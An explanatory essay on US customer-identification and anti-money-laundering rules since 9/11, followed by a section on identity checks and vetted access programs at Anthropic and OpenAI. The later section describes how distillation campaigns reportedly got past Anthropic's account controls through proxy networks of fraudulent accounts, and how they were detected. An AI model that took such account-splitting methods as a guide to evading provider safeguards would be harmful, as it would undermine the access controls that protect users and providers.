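Roth, Greenburg and Wille, in *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff study for the 9/11 Commission, concluded that the controls in place before the attacks could not have detected transactions as ordinary as the hijackers'. They also describe two earlier attempts to tighten the system. Pressure from the banking industry ended a plan to control foreign banks' accounts in the United States, and a plan to regulate money-transfer firms stalled in the bureaucracy. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks. Section 326 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying bank customers, which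 it did in a joint rule with the bank regulators in May 2003.

### One account, from opening to report

Suppose Ana has just moved from Portugal to Florida and wants a checking account. The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the current text of the rule, requires the bank to get her name, date of birth, street address and an identification number before it opens one. An American would give a taxpayer number, but Ana can give her passport number. Someone without a home address can use the address of a relative or another contact.

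The bank then has to verify the customer's details within a reasonable time, which may be after the account opens. It can inspect a document such as a passport, compare the customer's answers with a credit bureau's records, or do both. It must also have a procedure for applicants who have no photo ID or never visit a branch. The bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. For cases where it can't form that belief, it must decide in advance when to refuse or close an account and when to file a suspicious activity report.

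The bank keeps Ana's details for five years after she closes the account. It doesn't have to copy her passport, but it must record the document's type, number, place of issue, and dates of issue and expiry. It must also check whether she is on any list of known or suspected terrorists that the Treasury has designated for this purpose. Other laws forbid the bank from dealing with anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list.

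Banks identify a customer once but monitor the account for as long as it is open. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's staff study, describes this monitoring. Tellers learn to spot warning signs, and software compares each transaction with what the bank expects of that customer. For example, a large cash deposit is normal for Wal-Mart but not for someone who lives on a Social Security check.

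Suppose Ana told the bank that she earns $5,000 a month, and then deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four days. Each deposit is too small for a cash report, but together they look like a larger sum split up to avoid one. Bankers call this structuring, which is smurfing by a single person. The software alerts an analyst. Unless the analyst finds an innocent explanation, the bank has 30 days to file a SAR, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the system.

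The bank is not allowed to tell Ana that it has filed a SAR, but it may still ask her where the money came from, as regulators confirmed in September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Filing a report does not always stop the money. The commission's staff wrote that banks should refuse further transactions they find suspicious, but BuzzFeed News investigated a large leak of SARs in 2020 and found that banks were free to process such payments and profit from them.

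Investigators can also start with a name. Under section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act, FinCEN can send suspects' names to thousands of financial institutions, which normally have two weeks to say whether they have a matching account. Investigators then need a subpoena or similar order to see the transactions.

### What a stricter identity check would have changed

The hijackers opened their American accounts in their own names, using passports and other identity documents, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*. The Commission's staff found no evidence for newspaper reports that they had used false Social Security numbers. In some cases a bank employee had completed the form by entering a hijacker's date of birth or visa number in the empty Social Security number field. Police1 reported that Dennis Lormel, who led the FBI's inquiry into the plot's finances, described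 better checks for falsified applications as a lesson of the attacks, but the staff's findings give that lesson little support.

The 2003 rule would have let the September 11 hijackers open the same accounts, because it lets foreigners identify themselves by passport number, and the hijackers had passports. The rule would probably have produced better records, because bank employees would have had to ask for a real number instead of using a date of birth.

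Banks came closest to suspecting the hijackers in June 2001, when Marwan al-Shehhi tried to cash a check for $2,180 at a Florida branch. His documents showed different addresses, and staff thought the signature did not match the one on file. The manager refused the check and warned other branches to watch for fraud. Al-Shehhi might have lost the account if the bank had checked his address more strictly, but he could have used another hijacker's, and nothing about the incident suggested terrorism.

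Monitoring would have missed the hijackers too. They made occasional large deposits and many small withdrawals, as foreign students often do. No bank filed a SAR on them before the attacks, and the staff concluded that even with hindsight none should have. Afterward, the New York Clearinghouse, a group of the largest banks, worked with investigators to develop a financial profile of a terrorist. After two years it concluded that no such profile could be developed.

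An identity check mattered more for Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who sent much of the money. In April 2000 he wired $5,000 from an exchange house in Dubai that copied his work ID and recorded his phone number and work address. He sent another $114,500, mostly under aliases, from a different exchange house that required no identification. The staff don't say that he switched to avoid the check, but the case shows how easily someone could. The copied ID helped the FBI identify him, but only after the attacks. He had also given the second exchange house enough personal information for the FBI to unravel his aliases.

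### What a shared watch list would have changed

Giving banks a list of suspects to check might have helped find two of the 19 hijackers. By late August 2001 the government was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, and had reason to believe they were al-Qaeda operatives in the United States. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until 10 September. They paid for hotel rooms with their debit cards, and on 27 August al-Hazmi used his to buy tickets for American Airlines Flight 77. The FBI could have found them if it had known which banks to ask.

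The bank records would also have led to other hijackers. Hani Hanjour, who piloted Flight 77, opened an account at the same bank at the same time as al-Hazmi and gave the same address. Majed Moqed did so with al-Hazmi at another bank. Al-Hazmi's card was also used to buy his brother Salem's ticket. These records connected all five men who hijacked Flight 77, though the staff cautioned that nobody can say where an investigation would have gone from there.

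Checking names against a watch list when accounts were opened would not have caught al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi. They opened their first American account in February 2000, and the government did not put them on its watch list until late August 2001. Searching existing accounts could have worked. If the FBI had sent a section 314(a) request on 24 August, answers would have been due by 7 September, leaving four days to get the records and find the men. Banks have sometimes had to answer emergency requests in two days, which would have left about two weeks.

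No such channel existed in 2001. An agent would have had to ask thousands of banks one by one, and the staff thought even an experienced agent would probably not have thought of tracing the two men through banks. The founder of the FBI unit that now does this work told the staff it would find al-Mihdhar today "in a heartbeat". He was judging his own unit, but the staff also describe a terrorism case in which investigators found two accounts by ordinary methods, and a section 314(a) search then found 19 more.

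The hijackers were already using their real names, and the government lacked a quick way to search for them. Section 326 makes it harder to bank under a false name, and the best argument for it is that searches by name only find people who use their real ones. The other details the rule requires matter because many people share a name. An official at one large financial institution told the staff that there were 85 people named Mohamed Atta in New York City, so a search also needs a date of birth or passport number.

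Identity checks would not have kept the plotters from getting money either. The plot cost $400,000 to $500,000 over nearly two years, and al-Qaeda had a budget of about $30 million a year. Roth and colleagues considered it essentially impossible to cut off al-Qaeda's money, but found that tracking it was a very effective way to locate operatives and disrupt plots.

### How much the authorities use the reports

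Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Nobody knows how many of the SARs were useful, because law enforcement agencies usually don't keep track, as GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) reported. BuzzFeed News' sources said that nobody reads most SARs.

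GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's main portal to access 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. The share they actually used could be lower, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. It could also be higher, because investigators can read a summary without opening the report, and several large agencies search copies on their own systems. The figure doesn't apply to SARs, which are more likely to be useful because a bank has already judged the customer suspicious.

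Inflation explains much of the waste in cash reports. The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972, when it was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. Adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. Police value the reports, but an estimated 90% of the agencies that GAO surveyed could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

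The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which investigates tax crime and money laundering, has some of the best figures on outcomes. In 2025, 11.7% of its new criminal investigations began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. According to FinCEN, cash reports made up 9.2% of that 11.7%, so about 1% of investigations began with cash reports and about 10% with SARs. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticizes the Act, instead gives 11.7% as the share of investigations that began with SARs and 9.2% as the share that began with cash reports.

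The IRS also found at least one report about the main suspect in 88.6% of its new cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, since two-thirds of the suspects had a cash report, and people suspected of financial crime often handle a lot of cash. Many might have had reports on file whether or not anyone used them. The FBI's figures have the same weakness, but they allow a comparison between crimes:

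| FBI program | Active investigations linked to a SAR or cash report |
|---|---|
| Organized crime and drug enforcement | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% |
| Transnational organized crime (designated terrorist groups) | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 27.4% |
| International terrorism | 15.1% |

Terrorism prompted the identification rule, but terrorism investigations have the fewest links to bank reports. Only 58 of the 1,065 name-search requests made under section 314(a) in 2025 concerned terrorism. The searches could still be useful against terrorism, since there are few such cases and one success could save many lives. But the system mostly helps the police investigate drugs, fraud and tax evasion, which was its purpose before 2001.

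Supporters of the system point to the cases it helps solve. Financial tracking located terrorist operatives in a foreign country and prevented attacks there on several occasions, according to the 9/11 Commission's staff. The IRS reports that joint teams that review SARs seized $385.4 million in assets over three years. In 2025 victims of online fraud and similar schemes reported $362.6 million in losses to FinCEN's rapid response program, whose partners abroad froze half of that money and returned $95.5 million. Financial records help, but these figures don't measure how many of the cases police would have solved without them.

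Supporters also argue that the rules make crime more expensive. Most agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about cash reports and change their behavior to avoid them. The commission's staff described how launderers smuggle cash across the border, use less regulated money-transfer firms, or split deposits among dozens of accounts, which is slower and costs more. Many people evidently still split deposits, since banks reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring each year from 2019 through 2023. The extra cost to criminals could be the system's main benefit, but nobody seems to have measured it well.

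### How much criminal money the authorities seize

In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's economic output. It thought authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. In a 2020 article, Ronald Pol called anti-money laundering perhaps the world's least effective policy experiment. He estimated that it affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that banks and other firms spend over a hundred times more on compliance than authorities recover.

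Both estimates depend on a total that nobody can observe. The UN office combined earlier studies and gave a range of 2.1% to 4% of world output. Pol's comparison also depends on what counts as a compliance cost, since a bank would check some customers anyway to protect itself from fraud.

The main conclusion holds despite these doubts. If there were only half as much criminal money as the UN office thought, the share seized would be 0.4% instead of 0.2%, still tiny. The estimates don't measure crime that never happened because laundering the proceeds was too hard, or offenders whom financial records helped convict. They are also weak evidence about section 326 in particular, because authorities seize money for many reasons and laundering rules had existed for decades before it. As with Mexico's phone registers, researchers have no unaffected state to use as a comparison.

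### Companies as customers

Under section 326, a bank can verify a company's identity with documents such as its articles of incorporation or a business license. These prove that the company exists, but not who controls it. A criminal can hide behind a shell company, which has no real business, and the bank may never learn his name unless the company's founder or the agent who set it up discloses it.

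The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether those agents check clients' identities. In an experiment they describe in *Global Shell Games* (2014), they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation agents in 182 countries. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their ownership confidential. Under international standards, agents should identify such clients, normally with a certified copy of a passport or similar document.

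The researchers varied what the emails said. Some clients seemed harmless, and others came from places or lines of work that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international standards, and some offered extra money to avoid them. Because the researchers assigned the emails to agents at random, differences in the replies were probably due to the wording.

In 48% of replies, agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity document. Agents in tax havens followed the standards more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding agents of the rules made no difference, but offering to pay more made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Agents were often insensitive to signs of criminal risk.

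Some of the agents who did not ask for ID in their email replies might have asked for it before registering the company. The percentages also leave out agents who never replied, some of whom may have been suspicious. Even so, a criminal who could write to a dozen agents would probably find several willing to help. He could then present a bank with a company that had genuine documents. The company would serve the same purpose as a human straw buyer, without the risk that the person would get nervous or talk to the police.

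### The American register of company owners

Congress tried to close this gap in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act. It required most companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% or exercised substantial control. Each report gave the owner's name, date of birth, address and an identity document number. FinCEN began collecting reports in January 2024, and banks were to have access to them with the company's consent.

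Court rulings in December 2024 and January 2025 paused the deadlines for companies to report their owners. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies, which cut the number of companies covered from about 32.5 million to about 124,000, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent, according to Cohn's *FinCEN ends beneficial ownership reporting* (2026). Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need not name American owners.

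This leaves a large gap, because anyone who wants to hide behind a shell company can set one up in an American state instead of abroad, without reporting its owner to the register. The experiment with company agents suggests that such companies would not be hard to get. Foreigners can also own American companies, and the original rule would have put those owners on the register.

The register's record gives only limited support for keeping it. Six federal agencies had access in a pilot program, and the number of searches rose until September 2024, then fell sharply in October. FinCEN attributed the drop to the lawsuits and the changes to the program, but the first court ruling that GAO mentions came in December. By early 2026 three of the six agencies had left the program. However, few companies had reported when the searches began, because most had until January 2025 to do so. A search rarely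 helps when the register is nearly empty, and FinCEN ended the experiment before anyone could learn how useful a full register would be.

In March 2026 the database still held about 16.4 million reports, only about 15,000 of them from foreign companies. FinCEN had not yet decided what to do with the rest. Even if each of the 16.4 million reports came from a different company, they would cover only half the companies that originally had to file. According to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026), banks had hoped the database would help them check their customers, and now depend more on what a company tells them about its owners.

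### What the rules cost banks and customers

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that 11 banks each spent between $14,000 and $21 million on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. Verifying customers was the largest expense, averaging 29% of the cost, followed by reporting suspicious and other activity at 28%. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, but compliance costs are partly fixed, so they should be expected to fall hardest on small banks.

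Some customers lose their accounts entirely because it is often cheaper for a bank to drop a whole group than to check its members one by one, a practice known as de-risking. A bank earns little from a small charity or money-transfer firm, but it must pay for extra checks and may be fined if the customer turns out to be a criminal. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, including one against TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined a UBS subsidiary $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker. Regulators do not normally fine banks for turning away honest customers.

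Banks often close the accounts of money-transfer firms, which also harms the migrants who use them to send money home. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of about 250 such firms, including Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia. Dahabshiil went to court to delay the closure. A World Bank survey in 2015 found that 28% of the money-transfer companies that responded, and 45% of their agents, could no longer get banking services. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American nonprofits that worked abroad also reported difficulties with banks, such as delayed transfers or closed accounts.

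These surveys measure lost or difficult access, not the effect on the people who depended on the money. They also rely on self-reports, and firms that had lost an account may have been more willing to answer. Banks may also have dropped some customers for being unprofitable or because of well-founded suspicion. The numbers are still large enough to count as a real drawback of the rules, and there is no comparable evidence that dropping these customers reduced crime.

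De-risking can also weaken the system's main strength. A money-transfer firm that loses its bank account may move cash by courier, which leaves no bank record for investigators to search. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission's staff warned that banks, which had no reliable profile of a terrorist, might rely on religion, nationality or ethnicity and refuse customers who fit a stereotype. The staff thought this would be unfair and ineffective, because the vast majority of Muslim and Arab customers have no connection to terrorism.

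### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

FinCEN has cut back several parts of the system besides the ownership register. In October 2026 it dropped a proposed rule on cryptocurrency mixers, which make payments harder to trace, and a 2020 proposal on wallets that users control themselves (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). It also withdrew a 2020 plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings (Sidley, *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*), but savings to banks are a net gain to the public only if the rules did less good than they cost.

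In April 2026, FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed that banks concentrate on their riskiest customers, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Supervisors would pursue "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical mistakes. This could reduce de-risking if banks become less afraid of being fined over one bad customer, or increase it if they decide that avoiding high-risk customers is simpler than managing them.

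FinCEN requires money-transfer and similar firms along parts of the border with Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 instead of $10,000, under an order that runs until March 2027. In September 2026 it narrowed the order from whole counties to particular zip codes and dropped California and Arizona. The smaller area should reduce the number of useless reports, but it makes the order easier to avoid, since a courier can drive to a zip code it does not cover.

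FinCEN is also preparing a new rule on how banks must identify their customers and the owners of companies, according to *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026). If the rule still requires banks to find out who owns a company, they will have to do it without a register of American owners. If it requires less, a person opening a checking account could face a stricter identity check than someone who opens one through a company.

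## Identity checks introduced by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI ask only some of their customers for identification, whereas an American bank must identify everyone who opens an account. Some of these checks are risk-triggered, meaning the company asks only when an account or request looks risky. OpenAI also checks organizations that want certain models, and both companies run vetted access programs, which give approved users capabilities unavailable to the general public.

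### The distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of improving their own models by training them on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation. AI companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. But Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had broken its terms of service.

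Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary individually.

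The companies used proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. The networks spread requests across many accounts, just as smurfing spreads purchases of cold medicine across many buyers.

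Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, not by asking for documents. It looked at shared payment methods, the timing of requests and IP addresses, which indicate where a device connects to the internet. Hundreds of accounts sent variations on one prompt tens of thousands of times. Anthropic also used technical data attached to the requests to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched such data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

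This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accused. Anthropic also cited the campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips, so it had an interest in showing that the campaigns were large.

### Whether the campaigns led to the ID checks

Anthropic said it responded to the campaigns by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

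The link to the ID check that Anthropic introduced for other users less than two months later is only an inference. Anthropic named no incident and gave general reasons for the check: preventing abuse, enforcing its usage policies and complying with the law. *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, from the market research firm Forrester, mentions growing abuse by cybercriminals and new regulation as the background, but this is an analyst's interpretation.

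The timing of the ID checks fits the distillation campaigns better than their design does. The proxy networks spread their requests across third-party cloud platforms and Anthropic's API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to Claude. But the privacy policy that Anthropic later wrote to cover ID checks applies only to consumer accounts.

OpenAI announced its first ID requirement in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's report, so the report cannot have prompted it. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe uses of AI, according to Singh's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. Forrester guessed at more specific motives in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, such as blocking developers in hostile countries and tying each developer to one organization. The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn guessed in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*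 that OpenAI also wanted to stop people from registering many accounts, perhaps to train other models.

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models, days after their release. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify users' identities, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. This gave the company a strong reason to expand the identity checks it had already begun. It was checking some users in April, and it had published its new privacy policy on 8 June, days before the government acted.

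### How Anthropic checks a user

Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported on 17 April that Anthropic had begun asking some Claude users for identification. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quoted the company as telling users that this applied to a "small number of cases". Anthropic might ask when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during what it calls routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons.

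A paying Claude user may see the prompt when logging in. According to Балакирев (2026), *Нейросеть Claude начала блокировать аккаунты россиян после верификации*, an article from the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, the prompt leads to an Anthropic Verification Portal, and the user cannot use Claude until they finish. They select the country that issued their passport, photograph the passport, and take a selfie while turning their head. The passport photograph and the selfie serve the two tests in NIST's guideline. Turning the head makes it harder to fool the camera with a picture of someone else. Anthropic originally estimated that the process would take less than five minutes.

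Anthropic hired a company called Persona Identities to run the check. Persona also does age checks for ChatGPT and, for the game platform Roblox, estimates users' ages from their faces. Anthropic does not copy the images of Lena's passport and face to its own systems, but its staff can view them on Persona's, for example if she appeals against a ban. As the data controller, Anthropic decides how the data may be used and how long Persona keeps it.

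If the check fails, for example because of a blurry photo, Lena can try again several times and then ask Anthropic's staff for help. She must use an original, physical, government-issued document. Anthropic refuses photocopies, student cards, temporary paper IDs, and digital or mobile IDs. OpenAI has a similar list.

Neither company explains why it refuses digital IDs. A screenshot of one is easy to fake, but a proper mobile driver's license has the kind of digital signature that NIST requires for its top grade, so the companies are refusing some of the documents that are hardest to forge. They may have decided that supporting each government's system was too much work, or that physical cards were simpler to explain to users around the world.

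Anthropic has changed the procedure since April. The first version of its instructions covered only individuals and let them use a computer's webcam. The current version asks for a phone and also covers organizations, which must give their legal name, address and registration number, along with a photo ID for the person applying. The first version required Persona to delete data within limits Anthropic had set. The current one does not mention deletion and refers readers to the privacy policy.

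### The privacy policy of July 2026

Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June 2026 that took effect on 8 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. Under the policy, Anthropic may ask users to confirm their age or identity. It may collect images of documents and the details on them, photographs or videos of the user, the result of the check, and facial geometry templates, according to CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users*. A facial geometry template is a set of measurements that lets software recognize a face. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these templates may count as biometric information under some US state laws.

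Anthropic described the new policy as a way for users to keep their accounts. Its spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said the ID requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and let them appeal instead of being suspended, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

Aciman's description covers only flagged accounts, but according to Anthropic's instructions, users may also see the prompt during routine checks or when they try to use certain capabilities. Wallstreetcn reported that Anthropic told users in a June email that it might ask for verification in more situations as Claude's tasks became more complex. Claude can increasingly act for its users in other companies' apps, which makes it more important to know who gave an instruction. Anthropic has not said exactly what causes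 it to flag an account.

The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. It does not cover Team or Enterprise plans, or developers who use Claude through the API. Several news reports described these business customers as exempt, but they can still face identity checks outside the policy. Anthropic's current instructions provide for checking organizations, and a security company that wants Claude to do certain sensitive work must identify itself whichever plan it has.

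### Bans after users showed Russian passports

On 1 October 2026, users in Russia began to report that Anthropic had blocked their accounts. According to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), they included Roman Maresov, head of e-commerce at the Russian internet company Yandex, and a customer who had been paying $200 a month for over a year. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so it was enforcing an existing rule against people who had got around it, often with a VPN, which hides a user's location.

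The complaints later that month are harder to explain. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected reports from people who had lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport, including some who lived outside Russia. One lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before he lost his account. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. One person appealed without success and could only export his old chats.

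Anthropic's rules bar people who are physically in an unsupported country, companies registered there, those companies' employees anywhere in the world, and companies controlled by owners from such countries, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026). The rules do not mention citizenship. A passport shows its holder's citizenship but not where they live or work, so Anthropic was using the wrong evidence if it did treat a Russian passport as proof of a violation.

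The bans have other possible explanations. Anthropic's first instructions listed creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification, so someone who signed up in Moscow and then moved to Tbilisi might have broken the rules. Anthropic told the user in Georgia by letter that its systems had detected many signs of violations and that staff had confirmed them. The people who complained are also not a random sample, since a Russian whose passport passed would have had no reason to post about it. Some Chinese citizens passed verification, although China is also unsupported. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the bans, and Anthropic had not publicly responded to the complaints.

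These users submitted a document and then lost their accounts, and most seem to have received no specific explanation. Whatever the reason, the check did not give them a way to appeal.

### OpenAI's check on organizations

OpenAI's main identity requirement applies to developers, who use its models through an API to build their own products. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organizations would need to verify themselves with a government-issued ID to use some future models (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*). The process was meant to take a few minutes. One ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, a limit that 虎嗅网's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) describes as an obstacle to people who hoard and resell accounts.

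OpenAI now checks businesses and people separately, according to its *API Organization Verification*. A business gives its legal name, address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number. It must also describe its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the business for risk. The person applying may have to supply a physical ID and a selfie. Some products require both checks, but advertisers need only the business check.

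OpenAI's stated limit on reusing an ID has become stricter. It now allows each person to verify one account or organization, mentions no waiting period after which they can verify another, and warns that repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. A proxy service with 20,000 accounts would therefore need many willing people or convincing forgeries to verify them all.

A developer who fails the check keeps their existing access. They lose less than a Claude user who cannot pass, but their product may need the newest models. Passing does not guarantee access to every model, since some have further requirements.

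The check identifies the person who applied, who may not be the end user. An approved company may have hundreds of employees sending requests, and its app may pass on questions from thousands of customers. After an incident, OpenAI would know which company to contact but would need that company's records to identify the individual.

### ID and age checks in ChatGPT

OpenAI also asks some individuals for ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services, and it makes no exceptions to the process. It does not say what prompts a request. On 17 June 2026 a developer posted a screenshot of a ChatGPT request for a document and a live video selfie, during which the user had to turn their head and blink. Wallstreetcn treated this as a sign that OpenAI was extending checks to ordinary users, but one screenshot does not show how many people received the request.

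OpenAI checks age differently, using software since 20 January 2026 to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. The estimate is based on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses ChatGPT, and what age they gave. ChatGPT limits potentially harmful content for users the software classifies as probably under 18. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can remove the limits by submitting a selfie, an ID or both, depending on where they live.

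According to 虎嗅网, Persona handles the evidence and OpenAI learns only whether the person is an adult. An age check can therefore reveal much less to the company than an identity check, because it doesn't require a name. The user still has to show someone their face or passport, and the software can mistake adults who behave like teenagers for minors.

### Vetted access for security work

Identity checks matter more when a company uses them to decide who gets dangerous capabilities. A security consultant testing a hospital's network may ask an AI model for the same attack code as a criminal trying to break into it. Both companies' models block many such requests, but their vetted access programs relax the blocks for people who can show that they do defensive work.

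OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated ID checks, and soon announced further tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April the higher tiers included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. The program is now called Daybreak Access, with tiers named Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

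*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program. Customers may need it to confirm that a flaw is exploitable or to run a penetration test, which is a simulated attack that the target has authorized, but they do not need it to review their own code, fix known flaws or sort through security alerts. The program originally had one level of access and now has three, which apply to Anthropic's more recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

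| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals provide | Identity details, a description of their security work, a statement about their security controls | Government ID, a know-your-customer check, a hardware passkey |
| Organizations provide | The same, plus details of the organization | Details of the organization, its security capabilities and its intended defensive work |
| Access for individuals | Only the tier called Defense | Depends on OpenAI's review |
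| Access for organizations | Any of three tiers for API and Enterprise customers; Defense for Team customers | Depends on OpenAI's review |
| What approval unlocks | Advanced security work with fewer blocked requests | Models and capabilities that ordinary accounts lack |

These programs are closer to the European licenses for explosive ingredients than to an ID check at a pharmacy, because the applicant has to give a reason. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that approval is not automatic and depends on the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could help to strengthen cybersecurity generally. The last criterion probably favors established firms over students who are just starting out. Applicants can also lie about the intended use, which is harder to detect than a lie about their employer.

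Both companies also want to see what approved users do. Without records, they could not trace one who turned out to be an attacker. The earlier version of Anthropic's program required customers to let the company retain their data, so a firm whose contract prevented this had to set up a separate workspace. Botcrawl noted that OpenAI was more cautious about access through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic offers the program only to customers with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

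An approved account is valuable to a thief. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's program have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who do not use one go back to ordinary access. The requirement makes a stolen password much harder to use, but it cannot stop a member from handing the device to a friend.

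### Users' objections and the companies' answers

Many users object to giving anyone a copy of their passport. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that when Anthropic introduced its check, some users worried that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. The article also stated that Claude users in general would soon need ID, which went further than Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic answered that it collects the minimum data needed, does not train models on it, and does not share it for marketing. It said its contract with Persona limits what Persona may do with the data.

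Others object to Persona itself. According to the Miami Herald, one of its investors is Founders Fund, the firm started by Peter Thiel, who supports President Donald Trump and also has a stake in Anthropic. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks earlier in 2026 and backed off after users protested. These objections are about trust and are not evidence that Persona has misused anyone's data.

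Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images, but its spokesperson did not say when the company would have them deleted. Roblox, another Persona customer, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing them. Anthropic may need to keep images a little longer so that its staff can review appeals, but it could give a time limit without weakening the check.

Developers who use OpenAI's platform complained about both privacy and failures of the identity check. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's own forum, one developer feared that criminals would eventually leak his ID, and another had canceled his automatic payments. A third could not get through Persona's check. Another found that OpenAI had marked his organization as verified although he had done nothing further. One developer pointed out that the terms he was asked to accept covered marital status and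 tax forms as well as a face scan, though the check requires much less.

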